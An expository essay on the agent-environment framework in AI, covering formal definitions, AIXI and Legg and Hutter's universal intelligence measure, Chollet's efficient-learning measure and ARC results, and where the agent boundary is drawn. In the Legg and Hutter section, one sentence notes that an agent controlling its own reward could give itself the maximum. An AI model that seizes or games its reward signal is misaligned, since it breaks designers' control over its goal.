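# The Agent-Environment Framework as a Model of Intelligence and Alignment

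## What is the agent-environment framework, and which fields use it?

The agent-environment framework describes anything that senses and acts by splitting the modelled world into an agent and an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment returns percepts, which are whatever the agent receives. The exchange repeats, so what the agent does now can change what it receives later. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology, control engineering, economics and biology all use some form of this loop. Much work on AI alignment (the match between what an AI system does or aims at and what people want, or ought to want, of it) also starts from this framework.

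A household thermostat is about the simplest example of an agent. Its percept is a temperature reading, and its actions are turning the heater on and off. The room, the heater, the weather and anyone who opens a window are all part of the environment. If the thermostat can only distinguish cold from warm, there are four possible rules for choosing an action from the latest percept: on when cold and off when warm (the only useful one), the reverse, always on, and always off.

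Most real thermostats leave a gap between two thresholds so that the heater does not keep switching on and off. The heater might go on below 19 degrees and off above 21, with no change in between. At 20 degrees, the right action depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. The rule therefore has to use the history of the exchange, not just the current reading, which is why the general definitions are about histories.

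### The formal version

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact set of definitions. They begin with an interface: a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of percepts $\mathcal{E}$ (they write "observations"). The first set needs at least two members and the second only one, so an agent may be blind but must have something to choose between. A history is a finite record of the exchange so far, $h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$. Two functions do the rest:

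- The policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after each history.
- The environment $\mu(e \mid h, a)$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and the action that follows it.

Multiplying the two, step by step, gives the probability of any complete history:

$$P(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\, \mu(e_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k)$$

Abel and colleagues do not distinguish between an agent and its policy. Memory, learning and deliberation matter only through the actions they lead to, and the environment's internal workings only through the percepts they produce.

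Conventions vary slightly. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a percept as an observation paired with a number called the reward, and the agent is meant to maximise the long-run total of these rewards. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, has the same interface. Some writers have the agent move first and others the environment, but the order makes no substantive difference.

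Histories grow without limit, so practical work usually replaces them with states. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action, through transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and rewards $R(s, a)$. The agent sees the whole state, so knowing the earlier history wouldn't help it predict what follows. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment still has such a state, but the agent's percepts carry only part of the information about it, so the history becomes useful again. The thermostat with two thresholds needs its history because its percept doesn't include whether the heater is running. If it did, the latest percept would be enough.

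Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, points out that one can always describe a history-based environment as a POMDP by putting as much of the history into the hidden state as the dynamics require. The resulting state may be as unwieldy as the history it replaces. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, accept that their agent's world is technically a POMDP but say the formalism is of little use to them.

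### Two squares and a vacuum cleaner

The best-known informal definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Because it only has to be possible to view something this way, even a pocket calculator is an agent that displays 4 after someone types 2 + 2, though Russell and Norvig concede that this description does not help explain calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Course slides on the chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (2010), accordingly list thermostats alongside humans and robots.

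Their standing example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, which makes four percepts. It has three actions: Left, Right and Suck. An agent function assigns an action to every sequence of percepts, and for short sequences one can write it out as a table. There are 4 sequences of one percept, 16 of two and 64 of three, so a table for up to three percepts has 84 entries. Each entry can hold any of three actions. That allows $3^{84}$ agent functions, about $1.2 \times 10^{40}$, for a machine that takes three steps in a world of two squares. (The table can leave out the agent's own past actions, because for an agent that never randomises the earlier percepts already fix them.)

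The obvious function among these is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. It and 80 others depend only on the latest percept. If sucking always works and clean squares stay clean, an agent using this function will encounter only 18 of the 84 percept sequences. The world has eight starting arrangements (two positions for the cleaner and four patterns of dirt), which lead to four possible first percepts, six sequences of two and eight sequences of three. Changing the actions assigned to the other 66 sequences would not change the cleaner's behavior. The agent function covers every environment that shares the interface, so watching an agent in one environment reveals only part of the function.

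The same eight arrangements, which are the states of the environment, illustrate partial observability. The cleaner has only four possible percepts, and none of them shows whether the other square is dirty. With a sensor for both squares, it would have eight possible percepts, one for each state, and the problem would be an MDP.

Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function, a mathematical object that amounts to a complete table of actions for every percept sequence, from the agent program, the code that produces the table's entries on a physical machine, one percept at a time. The table for a cleaner that runs for 1,000 steps has a 603-digit number of entries, but a program for the obvious function needs only three lines. A table for chess would have at least $10^{150}$ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. They see the central problem of AI as getting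 a small program to produce the behaviour that the table specifies.

Some agent functions cannot be implemented on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines $\mathit{Feasible}(M)$ as the set of agent functions that some program on machine $M$ implements, where an answer counts only if it comes at the right time step. In tournament chess on a personal computer, for example, a program could in principle search every line to the end of the game and return the best move, but the clock would run out long before it finished. The program therefore does not implement the best agent function, which would have moved in time. A definition based only on percepts and actions thus specifies what good behaviour would be but leaves open whether anything could produce it.

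### From the tick to reinforcement learning

The idea of a loop between agent and environment predates AI. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) described animal behaviour as a "functional cycle" of perceiving and acting, and New World Encyclopedia's *Jakob von Uexküll* dates an early circular scheme of his to the *Theoretische Biologie* of 1920. In his famous example, a tick waits on a branch until it senses butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, and then drops. When it lands, the touch of hair ends the first cycle and sets the tick crawling. The warmth of bare skin starts the third cycle, and the tick bores in. Each action changes the tick's situation so that it can sense the next cue.

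von Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, wrote that what an animal perceives and what it brings about form one closed unit, and he called that unit its environment. The tick's environment in this sense contains butyric acid and hardly anything else of the meadow around it. AI researchers use the same word for everything that is not the agent, whether the agent can sense it or not.

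Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener named in 1948, described both animals and machines with a single theory of feedback, in which a system measures a result, compares it with a goal and corrects the difference. Control engineers had already been building feedback loops for decades. Aslanides calls the agent-environment loop "the standard cybernetic model". In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams divide control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking problems, the controller must keep a system close to a reference, as a thermostat does. In optimal control problems, it must maximise or minimise some measure of the system's behaviour, and there need not be a reference. Richard Bellman introduced Markov decision processes in 1957 for optimal control problems.

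The framework's theory of the goal comes from economics. Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, formalised the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Economists have used this model to prove theorems about markets, though Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have limited time to deliberate. The agent-environment loop is needed only when one choice changes the options available later.

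Psychologists studied learning by trial and error. Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect" holds that responses that satisfy an animal become more likely when the situation recurs. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, later combined this idea with the mathematics of optimal control.

| Field | Agent | Environment | Percept | Action | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
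| Uexküll's biology | subject | Umwelt | perceptual cue | effect | no separate term |
| Psychology | organism | environment | stimulus | response | reward |
| Cybernetics | regulator | regulated system | feedback | correction | value to hold |
| Control theory | controller | plant | state | control signal | reference or cost |
| Economics | consumer or firm | market | information, prices | choice | utility |
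| Reinforcement learning | agent | environment or world | observation | action | reward |

### Sutton's common model

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that a single theory underlies these vocabularies. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) includes only what the disciplines share, which leaves out vision, objects, three-dimensional space, language and other agents. The interface consists of action, observation and reward. He places the source of the reward in the world because the agent does not directly control it.

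Inside the agent he puts four components around a "subjective state", the agent's running summary of its history.

- Perception updates the summary from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation, without going back over the full history. For an Atari game the summary might be the last four video frames and the latest action. For a POMDP it can be a probability distribution over the hidden states.
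- The reactive policy maps the subjective state to an action, and has to do so quickly.
- The value function maps the subjective state to a number, the total reward the agent can expect from there on.
- The transition model predicts which state would follow each possible action.

In this scheme, an agent plans by using its transition model to predict the outcomes of actions it has not taken, rating those outcomes with the value function, and shifting its policy towards the actions with higher-rated outcomes.

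The obvious design for the vacuum cleaner has little more than a reactive policy. If each move loses a point, the cleaner will keep moving between two clean squares and losing points. A perception component that remembered the other square would let it reach the subjective state "both clean", which no single percept contains. With a transition model and a value function, it could then calculate that sucking at a clean floor loses no points and moving to the other square loses one.

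The four components satisfy the intersection rule less well than the interface does. Sutton grants that few agents have all four in developed form, and that engineers often treat perception as given and outside the agent. He also acknowledges that the model lacks exploration, curiosity, and any explicit role for predicting observations, as opposed to rewards. He leaves out subtasks that the agent sets for itself, a favourite idea of his, because too few disciplines have taken it up. Within the year, the Alberta Plan had changed the model to allow several policies, each with its own value function, some of which may serve quantities other than reward. This fits Sutton's stated aim of providing a starting point against which others could describe their designs.

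### Separate discovery or common descent

If biologists, engineers and economists had each arrived at this loop independently, their agreement would be some evidence that it captures a real feature of intelligent behaviour, but if they took it from one another, they should count as one source of evidence rather than three.

Cybernetics cannot be the framework's only ancestor, because earlier accounts of different problems already contain parts of the agent-environment loop. Uexküll's scheme dates from 1920, 28 years before Wiener's book. Thorndike's law of effect is older still, and Ramsey was also working on the logic of belief and choice before Wiener's book appeared.

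The evidence that these fields took the model from a common source is stronger for its more specific versions. Sutton traces the modern meaning of reward, a number that arrives at every step and whose sum the agent maximises, to work on Markov decision processes in optimal control and operations research in the 1960s. This meaning is now also standard in economics, neuroscience and psychology. One of his main examples of fruitful exchange is the 1997 proposal that dopamine signals an error in predicted reward, which came into neuroscience from reinforcement learning. Rüting describes how Uexküll's early work in biology influenced Ludwig von Bertalanffy's system theory and the ethology of Konrad Lorenz and Nico Tinbergen. An earlier edition of *Intelligent Agents* has the agent act through "effectors", a physiologists' word that also appears in English translations of Uexküll, but this is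 weak evidence of borrowing because the word was in general use.

Part of the agreement may arise because the framework is broad enough to describe even a pocket calculator, so it fits whatever a discipline studies. It also keeps only what the disciplines share, which guarantees that they agree on it. The fields differ more than the table's column headings suggest. Economists treat preferences as part of the chooser, whereas Sutton places reward in the world. Uexküll's environment grows and shrinks with the animal, unlike a control engineer's plant (the system being controlled).

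The basic loop probably has several origins, and its spread is a sign that people find it convenient. The version that dominates AI theory, with discrete steps, Markov states and a numerical reward, takes most of its form from one lineage, so its popularity among researchers in that lineage adds little evidence for the framework. Stronger evidence would have to come from cases where the framework could fail because one of its six assumptions might not hold.

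1. Someone has already drawn the boundary. The definitions start from a set of actions and a set of percepts, and neither set exists until a modeller has decided what counts as the agent. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is one attempt to find the boundary in the system itself.

2. The percept and action sets never change. Aslanides also makes every action available in every state, so that a simulation must specify what happens even after an illegal move. A person who learns to read or picks up a tool seems to gain percepts and actions that were not on any earlier list.

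3. Perception and action are separate. They run along two different channels and take turns, and between turns the world waits.

4. The agent's workings lie outside the environment. The function $\mu$ takes the history as its input and never the policy, so two agents that have done the same things so far must face the same odds. Aslanides calls the model "implicitly dualistic", since a real agent is a part of its environment, and theories of embedded agents begin from that fact. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes a smaller step and lets the percepts depend on the agent function as well, so that an environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

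5. The goal comes from outside. For Sutton the world generates the reward. Russell and Subramanian use a utility function that is external to the agent and to the environment and that defines the designer's problem. Neither version has the agent set the standard by which its success is judged.

6. There is one agent, with one fixed policy. Any other agents count as environment. Russell and Norvig ask when a self-driving taxi should treat another car as an agent and not as a moving object, and their test is whether the car's behaviour is best described as maximising something that depends on what the taxi does. The policy is fixed in the sense that a single function covers every possible history, including all the learning that will ever take place. Abel and colleagues accept that definition and reject a habit that goes with it, the habit of treating learning as a search that ends once the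 agent has found a good solution. They define a class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning.

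## Can intelligence be measured by how well an agent acts across environments?

Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent includes a pocket calculator, so it doesn't distinguish intelligent agents from others. The best-known proposal for doing so, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by the reward it earns across every environment it could face. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter had already devised AIXI. Their paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) condensed a range of psychologists' definitions into an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the full derivation, expressing each part of that phrase mathematically.

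### From a phrase to a formula

Legg and Hutter use rewards to give an agent its goal, much as a trainer does with a dog, because they could not assume that every agent understands instructions. As in Sutton's model, the reward comes from the environment, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal, at least if a single number can express it. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world. They don't let the agent control the reward because it could then give itself the maximum.

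Legg and Hutter measure an agent's ability to achieve its goal by the total reward it can expect. This total can be infinite, and the usual fix is to discount later rewards. But an agent that discounts by 5% per step effectively looks only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the discount rate, some tasks require looking further. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then the undiscounted expected sum of rewards, $V^\pi_\mu = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_i r_i\right) \le 1$.

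The definition's "wide range" covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including random ones. A series of coin flips qualifies because a very short program can give the probability of each side as one half, even though no program can predict the flips.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and they defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An IQ test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. To measure simplicity, they fix a reference machine $U$, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of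 the shortest program that computes $\mu$ on that machine. Each extra bit halves the weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

$E$ is the set of admissible environments, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence. $K$ measures an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

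*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe and does not by itself imply that a test should give simple worlds more weight.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. Its score rises if it remembers two steps instead of one, and again if it plans two steps ahead. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground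 slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding brings more than five times the reward of resting for the same two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

### AIXI's action rule

AIXI is the agent that maximises $\Upsilon$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it as a policy that is optimal in the "universal mixture" $\xi$, a weighted blend of all the environments. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, one can write the rule for its action at step $t$ as

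$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p,\, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-|p|}$$

The second line describes learning. It adds up the weights of all programs $p$ that would output the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when given the actions $a_{1:m}$, where a program of length $|p|$ has weight $2^{-|p|}$. The sum excludes any program that contradicts what the agent has already seen. The first line describes planning. AIXI considers every possible future to the end of its life, averages over the percepts that might come, assumes that it will choose its later actions in the same way, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

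No computer can carry out this rule, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. The rule also places AIXI outside the world it models.

The expected reward in a weighted mixture of environments is the weighted average of the expected rewards in each, so $\Upsilon(\pi)$ equals the reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\xi$. AIXI is therefore optimal almost by definition. It does best on average, under the chosen weights, for an agent that does not yet know which environment it is in, but it may not do best in the environment it actually faces. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes earns the note, until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player learns to say yes and dies, while one who misses the pattern might survive.

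### The choice of reference machine

The formula needs a reference machine, and the informal definition leaves that choice open. Suppose there are only three environments and an agent makes a single move, left or right. Agent A always plays left, which earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two. Agent B always plays right, which earns nothing in the first and 1 in each of the other two. The shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one machine, and 3, 1 and 2 bits on another.

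| Agent | Reward in environments 1, 2, 3 | Score with $K$ = 1, 2, 3 | Score with $K$ = 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |

Both agents behave as before, but their ranking has flipped, even though no program length changed by more than two bits. Because left and right are the only moves, A is also AIXI built on the first machine, and B is AIXI built on the second. Each is the most intelligent agent by its own machine's weights and the least intelligent by the other's.

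Legg and Hutter already listed this dependence as a weakness in 2006, though they expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They had some reason to expect this, since switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. In pure prediction, where the data arrive regardless of what the predictor guesses, the constant adds only a limited number of early mistakes. But an agent's actions affect what data it sees, so it may never see the data that would correct its mistakes.

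Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy and build a machine that gives a large weight to one environment. This environment sends the same percepts as the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Following the policy therefore produces no evidence against this environment. With the construction's one parameter set to 0.01, AIXI continues to assign a 99% probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs. It will keep to the policy as long as the reward it expects from the policy exceeds 1% of the maximum. A seven-bit program is enough to make the dogmatic machine imitate the ordinary one (the reverse takes a program long enough to describe the policy). In a game of predicting bits, AIXI could get stuck on a policy that is right a third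 of the time, even though guessing by coin flip would be right half the time.

For any reference machine, an AIXI built on some other machine would score almost the minimum on the measure under the first machine's weights. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum under some machine's weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable, time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

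The older claims for AIXI are also weak. Hutter had proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the example above, A and B are both Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, because for any two policies that act differently, some computable environment gives the first a higher reward than the second. Legg and Hutter had also cited a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any class of environments where a general agent can. The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy can converge to optimal performance in all of them.

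AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own actions on any machine, but it may never learn about better actions it has not tried. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and suggests more exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. Leike and Hutter point to an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum on any machine. But BayesExp has to take actions it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. An agent can even meet this standard by walking into a trap, because no action available inside the trap would do much better.

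Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. In 2010, Markus Müller sought a natural reference machine, which might have made the theory absolute. He tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that no stable ranking of that kind exists. A value of $\Upsilon$ therefore measures how well an agent does in the worlds that a particular machine can describe briefly. That can still be useful to someone with a reason to care about those worlds.

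### Running the test

The dogmatic machine is contrived, so ordinary machines may still give sensible rankings. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried one based on BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They generated environments by writing random programs. Longer programs come up less often, so the sampling already gives them less weight, and an agent's score is its average reward over the sample. They discarded programs that ran for too long. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

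They compared six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, a series of standard reinforcement learners came next, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. On shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or the order in which the program wrote reward and observation, did not qualitatively change the results.

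This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Legg and Veness thought they already knew how the six agents ranked, and all the machines were variants of BF. They call the result one data point, though they are somewhat reassured that BF was the first machine they tried. Almost 40% of the programs were at most ten symbols long, and many of the environments at around 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them. They suggest that a machine resembling the real world would make a better test, but it would be much harder to build and could no longer be called neutral.

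In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small random environments, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score very highly on a universal scale of intelligence.

### Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that there is no universal scale of intelligence on which humans can be scored. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people can run, swim and climb, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. A test therefore has to start from a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet thinks we can meaningfully assess only the range that matters to humans. He explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's measure.

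His other disagreement is about performance. Developers can buy skill at any known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying endless training data. OpenAI's Dota 2 player trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, yet within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet puts the intelligence in the process that produces a skill. In simplified notation his measure is

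$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{G_{T,C}}{B_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is how much the tester values reaching that level. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that get the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p(C)$. $B_T$ is how much of the solution was built into the system at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ is how much relevant new information it received in training. $G_{T,C}$ is how much of the solution can't be derived from the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training cases. Other things being equal, a system that needs three times as much information to reach the same skill gets a third of the score.

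Legg and Hutter's measure partly reflects how well an agent learns. An agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, and Deep Blue scores lower than a simple table learner. But the measure makes no deduction for built-in knowledge. Leike and Hutter point out that a table of AIXI's first moves can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Such a table learns nothing, so Chollet's criticism seems right if "intelligence" means an ability to learn. Legg and Hutter can answer that an agent with a high $\Upsilon$ would be extremely powerful whatever one calls it. How it got its abilities may not matter to someone who wants to know what a machine could do.

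Chollet's formula also depends on the choice of reference machine, since $B$, $E$ and $G$ are all calculated from the lengths of shortest programs. The weights $\omega_T$ add an openly subjective choice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

Chollet also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that humans seem to be born with, such as the fact that objects persist. Neither an AI system taking the test nor its developers should have seen the puzzles before.

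AI systems have now largely caught up with these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in results released on 4 December 2026. The best team scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores systems by how many moves they need to solve a game the first time they play it, compared with people.

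Scores on these games depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness in September 2026, and the news site EconoTimes (2026) reports 99.9% with a provider's adapter. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a different system around it. OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score by letting the model keep its reasoning and compress its older context. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December.

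These results show that current systems can work out unfamiliar games in few moves. They are weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because counting moves leaves out what a model learned in training, which his formula would put in the denominator. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a separate worry that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. The benchmark's third version is also closer to Legg and Hutter's design, because both average an agent's performance over environments that the agent has to explore.

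### Weinbaum and Veitas: where agents and goals come from

Both measures start with a finished agent and a task for it to do. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) think this leaves out the most important part, which is how something becomes an agent distinct from its surroundings and comes to treat some situations as problems. This has to happen before it can solve any problem. A baby learning to talk, for example, has nothing clear to say at first. They call this process open-ended intelligence and describe it as continuous sense-making that brings agents, objects and goals into being together.

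Weinbaum and Veitas anticipate something like the reply that Legg and Hutter's agent has no particular goal because it faces all of them. They argue that a universal goal would be absurd, because any course of action that served part of it would damage another part. Leike and Hutter make nearly the same point mathematically by proving that every policy is Pareto optimal. $\Upsilon$ ranks agents only because the reference machine gives some environments more weight than others, so the choice of machine supplies the point of view that Weinbaum and Veitas find missing.

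They also complain that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals may take shape during the interaction. This is less convincing as stated, because the sum runs over all computable environments, and many of those contain computable agents that learn and change. The sum does leave out environments containing something incomputable, such as a second AIXI.

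Legg and Hutter's main defence is that without an objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. That is a good reason to include goals in a test, but it does not show that forming goals takes no intelligence. A test that supplies the goal cannot detect the ability to form one. Weinbaum and Veitas offer no way to measure this ability either. They admit that intelligence is harder to formalise with fewer assumptions, and they present their account as a complement to the standard definition.

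### Alexander and colleagues: environments that simulate the agent

Legg and Hutter's sum leaves out environments that can simulate the agent. Samuel Alexander and colleagues add them in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*. In their "Tempting Button" game, a button is present on a quarter of the turns. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and -1 for leaving it alone. When there is no button, the environment runs a copy of the agent to check whether it would have pushed one. The reward is -1 if it would have and 1 if not.

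An agent that always pushes the button averages $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ per turn, and one that never pushes it averages $+0.5$. Yet whenever the button is there, pushing it gives an immediate reward and does no harm later. To do well, an agent has to notice that its own disposition to push loses it points in rooms without a button. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps. Three averaged between $-0.45$ and $-0.50$, close to the score for always pushing, and the fourth averaged $-0.24$.

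The extended measure keeps Legg and Hutter's formula but sums over the larger set of environments. Suppose two agents act identically in every history that could occur, and differ only in what they would do after a move that neither ever makes. The original measure, $\Upsilon$, always gives them the same score. The extended measure can tell them apart, because an extended environment can run a copy of each agent on a history containing that move and reward the two agents differently.

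A defender of the original measure could argue that this tests something else, and Alexander and colleagues themselves call it self-reflection. People and companies often respond to what they expect someone to do, so some of the added environments have practical relevance, even if it may seem unfair to penalise an agent for a move it would never have occasion to make. The choice of reference machine again determines how much these environments count. To prove that two such agents can get different overall scores, Alexander and colleagues choose a machine that puts almost all the weight on a single environment.

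## Does it matter where the line between agent and environment is drawn?

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both score an agent whose percepts and actions someone has already defined, but many systems allow more than one reasonable definition. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts with programs that learn to play Atari games. The game produces a high-resolution screen, and programmers usually shrink it before passing it to the neural network that chooses the moves. The agent's percept is the small image if the shrinking is part of the environment and the full screen if it is part of the agent, though the program runs the same way under either description.

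Moving the line changes the optimal value function, $Q^*(s, a)$, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays perfectly from then on. Two full screens may differ in a detail that is lost when they are shrunk. $Q^*$ can give them different values if the shrinking happens inside the agent, but must give them the same value if it happens in the environment. Many proofs about reinforcement learning assume that the learner can represent $Q^*$, so the choice of boundary affects which function the learner is assumed to be able to represent.

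### Two contexts and one prediction

Jiang's smallest example is a task with one step and one available action. The context is A or B with equal probability, and the action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner is supposed to choose the function that best predicts the reward, but its only candidate predicts 0.5 in both contexts. Its average reward will be 0.5 regardless of what anyone proves about the learner.

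Because that function treats A and B alike, one can equally describe the task as having a single context in which the action pays 1 or 0 at random. A standard kind of theorem puts a lower limit on the learner's expected reward $v$:

$$v \;\ge\; v^* - 2\sqrt{C\,(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable expected reward, which is 0.5 under both descriptions. $C$ measures how well the training data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 when there is only one action. $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data, and is 0 if data are unlimited. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the mean squared difference between $Q^*$ and the closest function available to the learner.

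With a single context, $Q^*$ is 0.5, the learner's function matches it, and the theorem guarantees 0.5. With two contexts, $Q^*$ is 1 in A and 0 in B, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}} = \tfrac12(0.5)^2 + \tfrac12(0.5)^2 = 0.25$. The guarantee becomes $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$, which is worthless because rewards are never below 0. Any other bound that penalises the mismatch would also be below 0.5.

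Jiang fixes this by requiring a function $f^*$ that is right on average rather than in each context. Its average prediction must equal the average reward under every way of acting that the learner's functions could produce. The constant 0.5 meets this requirement under both descriptions, and the new theorem guarantees 0.5 for both.

Jiang needs a second condition because a function that is right on average can have a larger squared error than one that is wrong on average. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts. A function that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25. A function that predicts 0.6 in both has a squared error of 0.01, so a learner that minimises squared error will choose it. Jiang therefore also requires every other function's squared error to exceed that of $f^*$ by exactly the mean squared difference between the two functions' predictions.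 He extends the method to multi-step tasks for an algorithm that is the prototype of the one that first learned to play Atari games from pixels.

The repaired guarantee compares the learner with the best policy its own functions can express, so it doesn't show how much more reward a learner with sharper perception might get. Checking the conditions would take a lot of work, because they cover every function and every way of acting. Jiang concedes that his general test for whether a proof depends on the boundary is not fully rigorous. He expects his approach to keep its advantage when no function meets the conditions exactly, but hasn't proved it. He also doesn't want to abandon the older proofs, which are mathematically easier.

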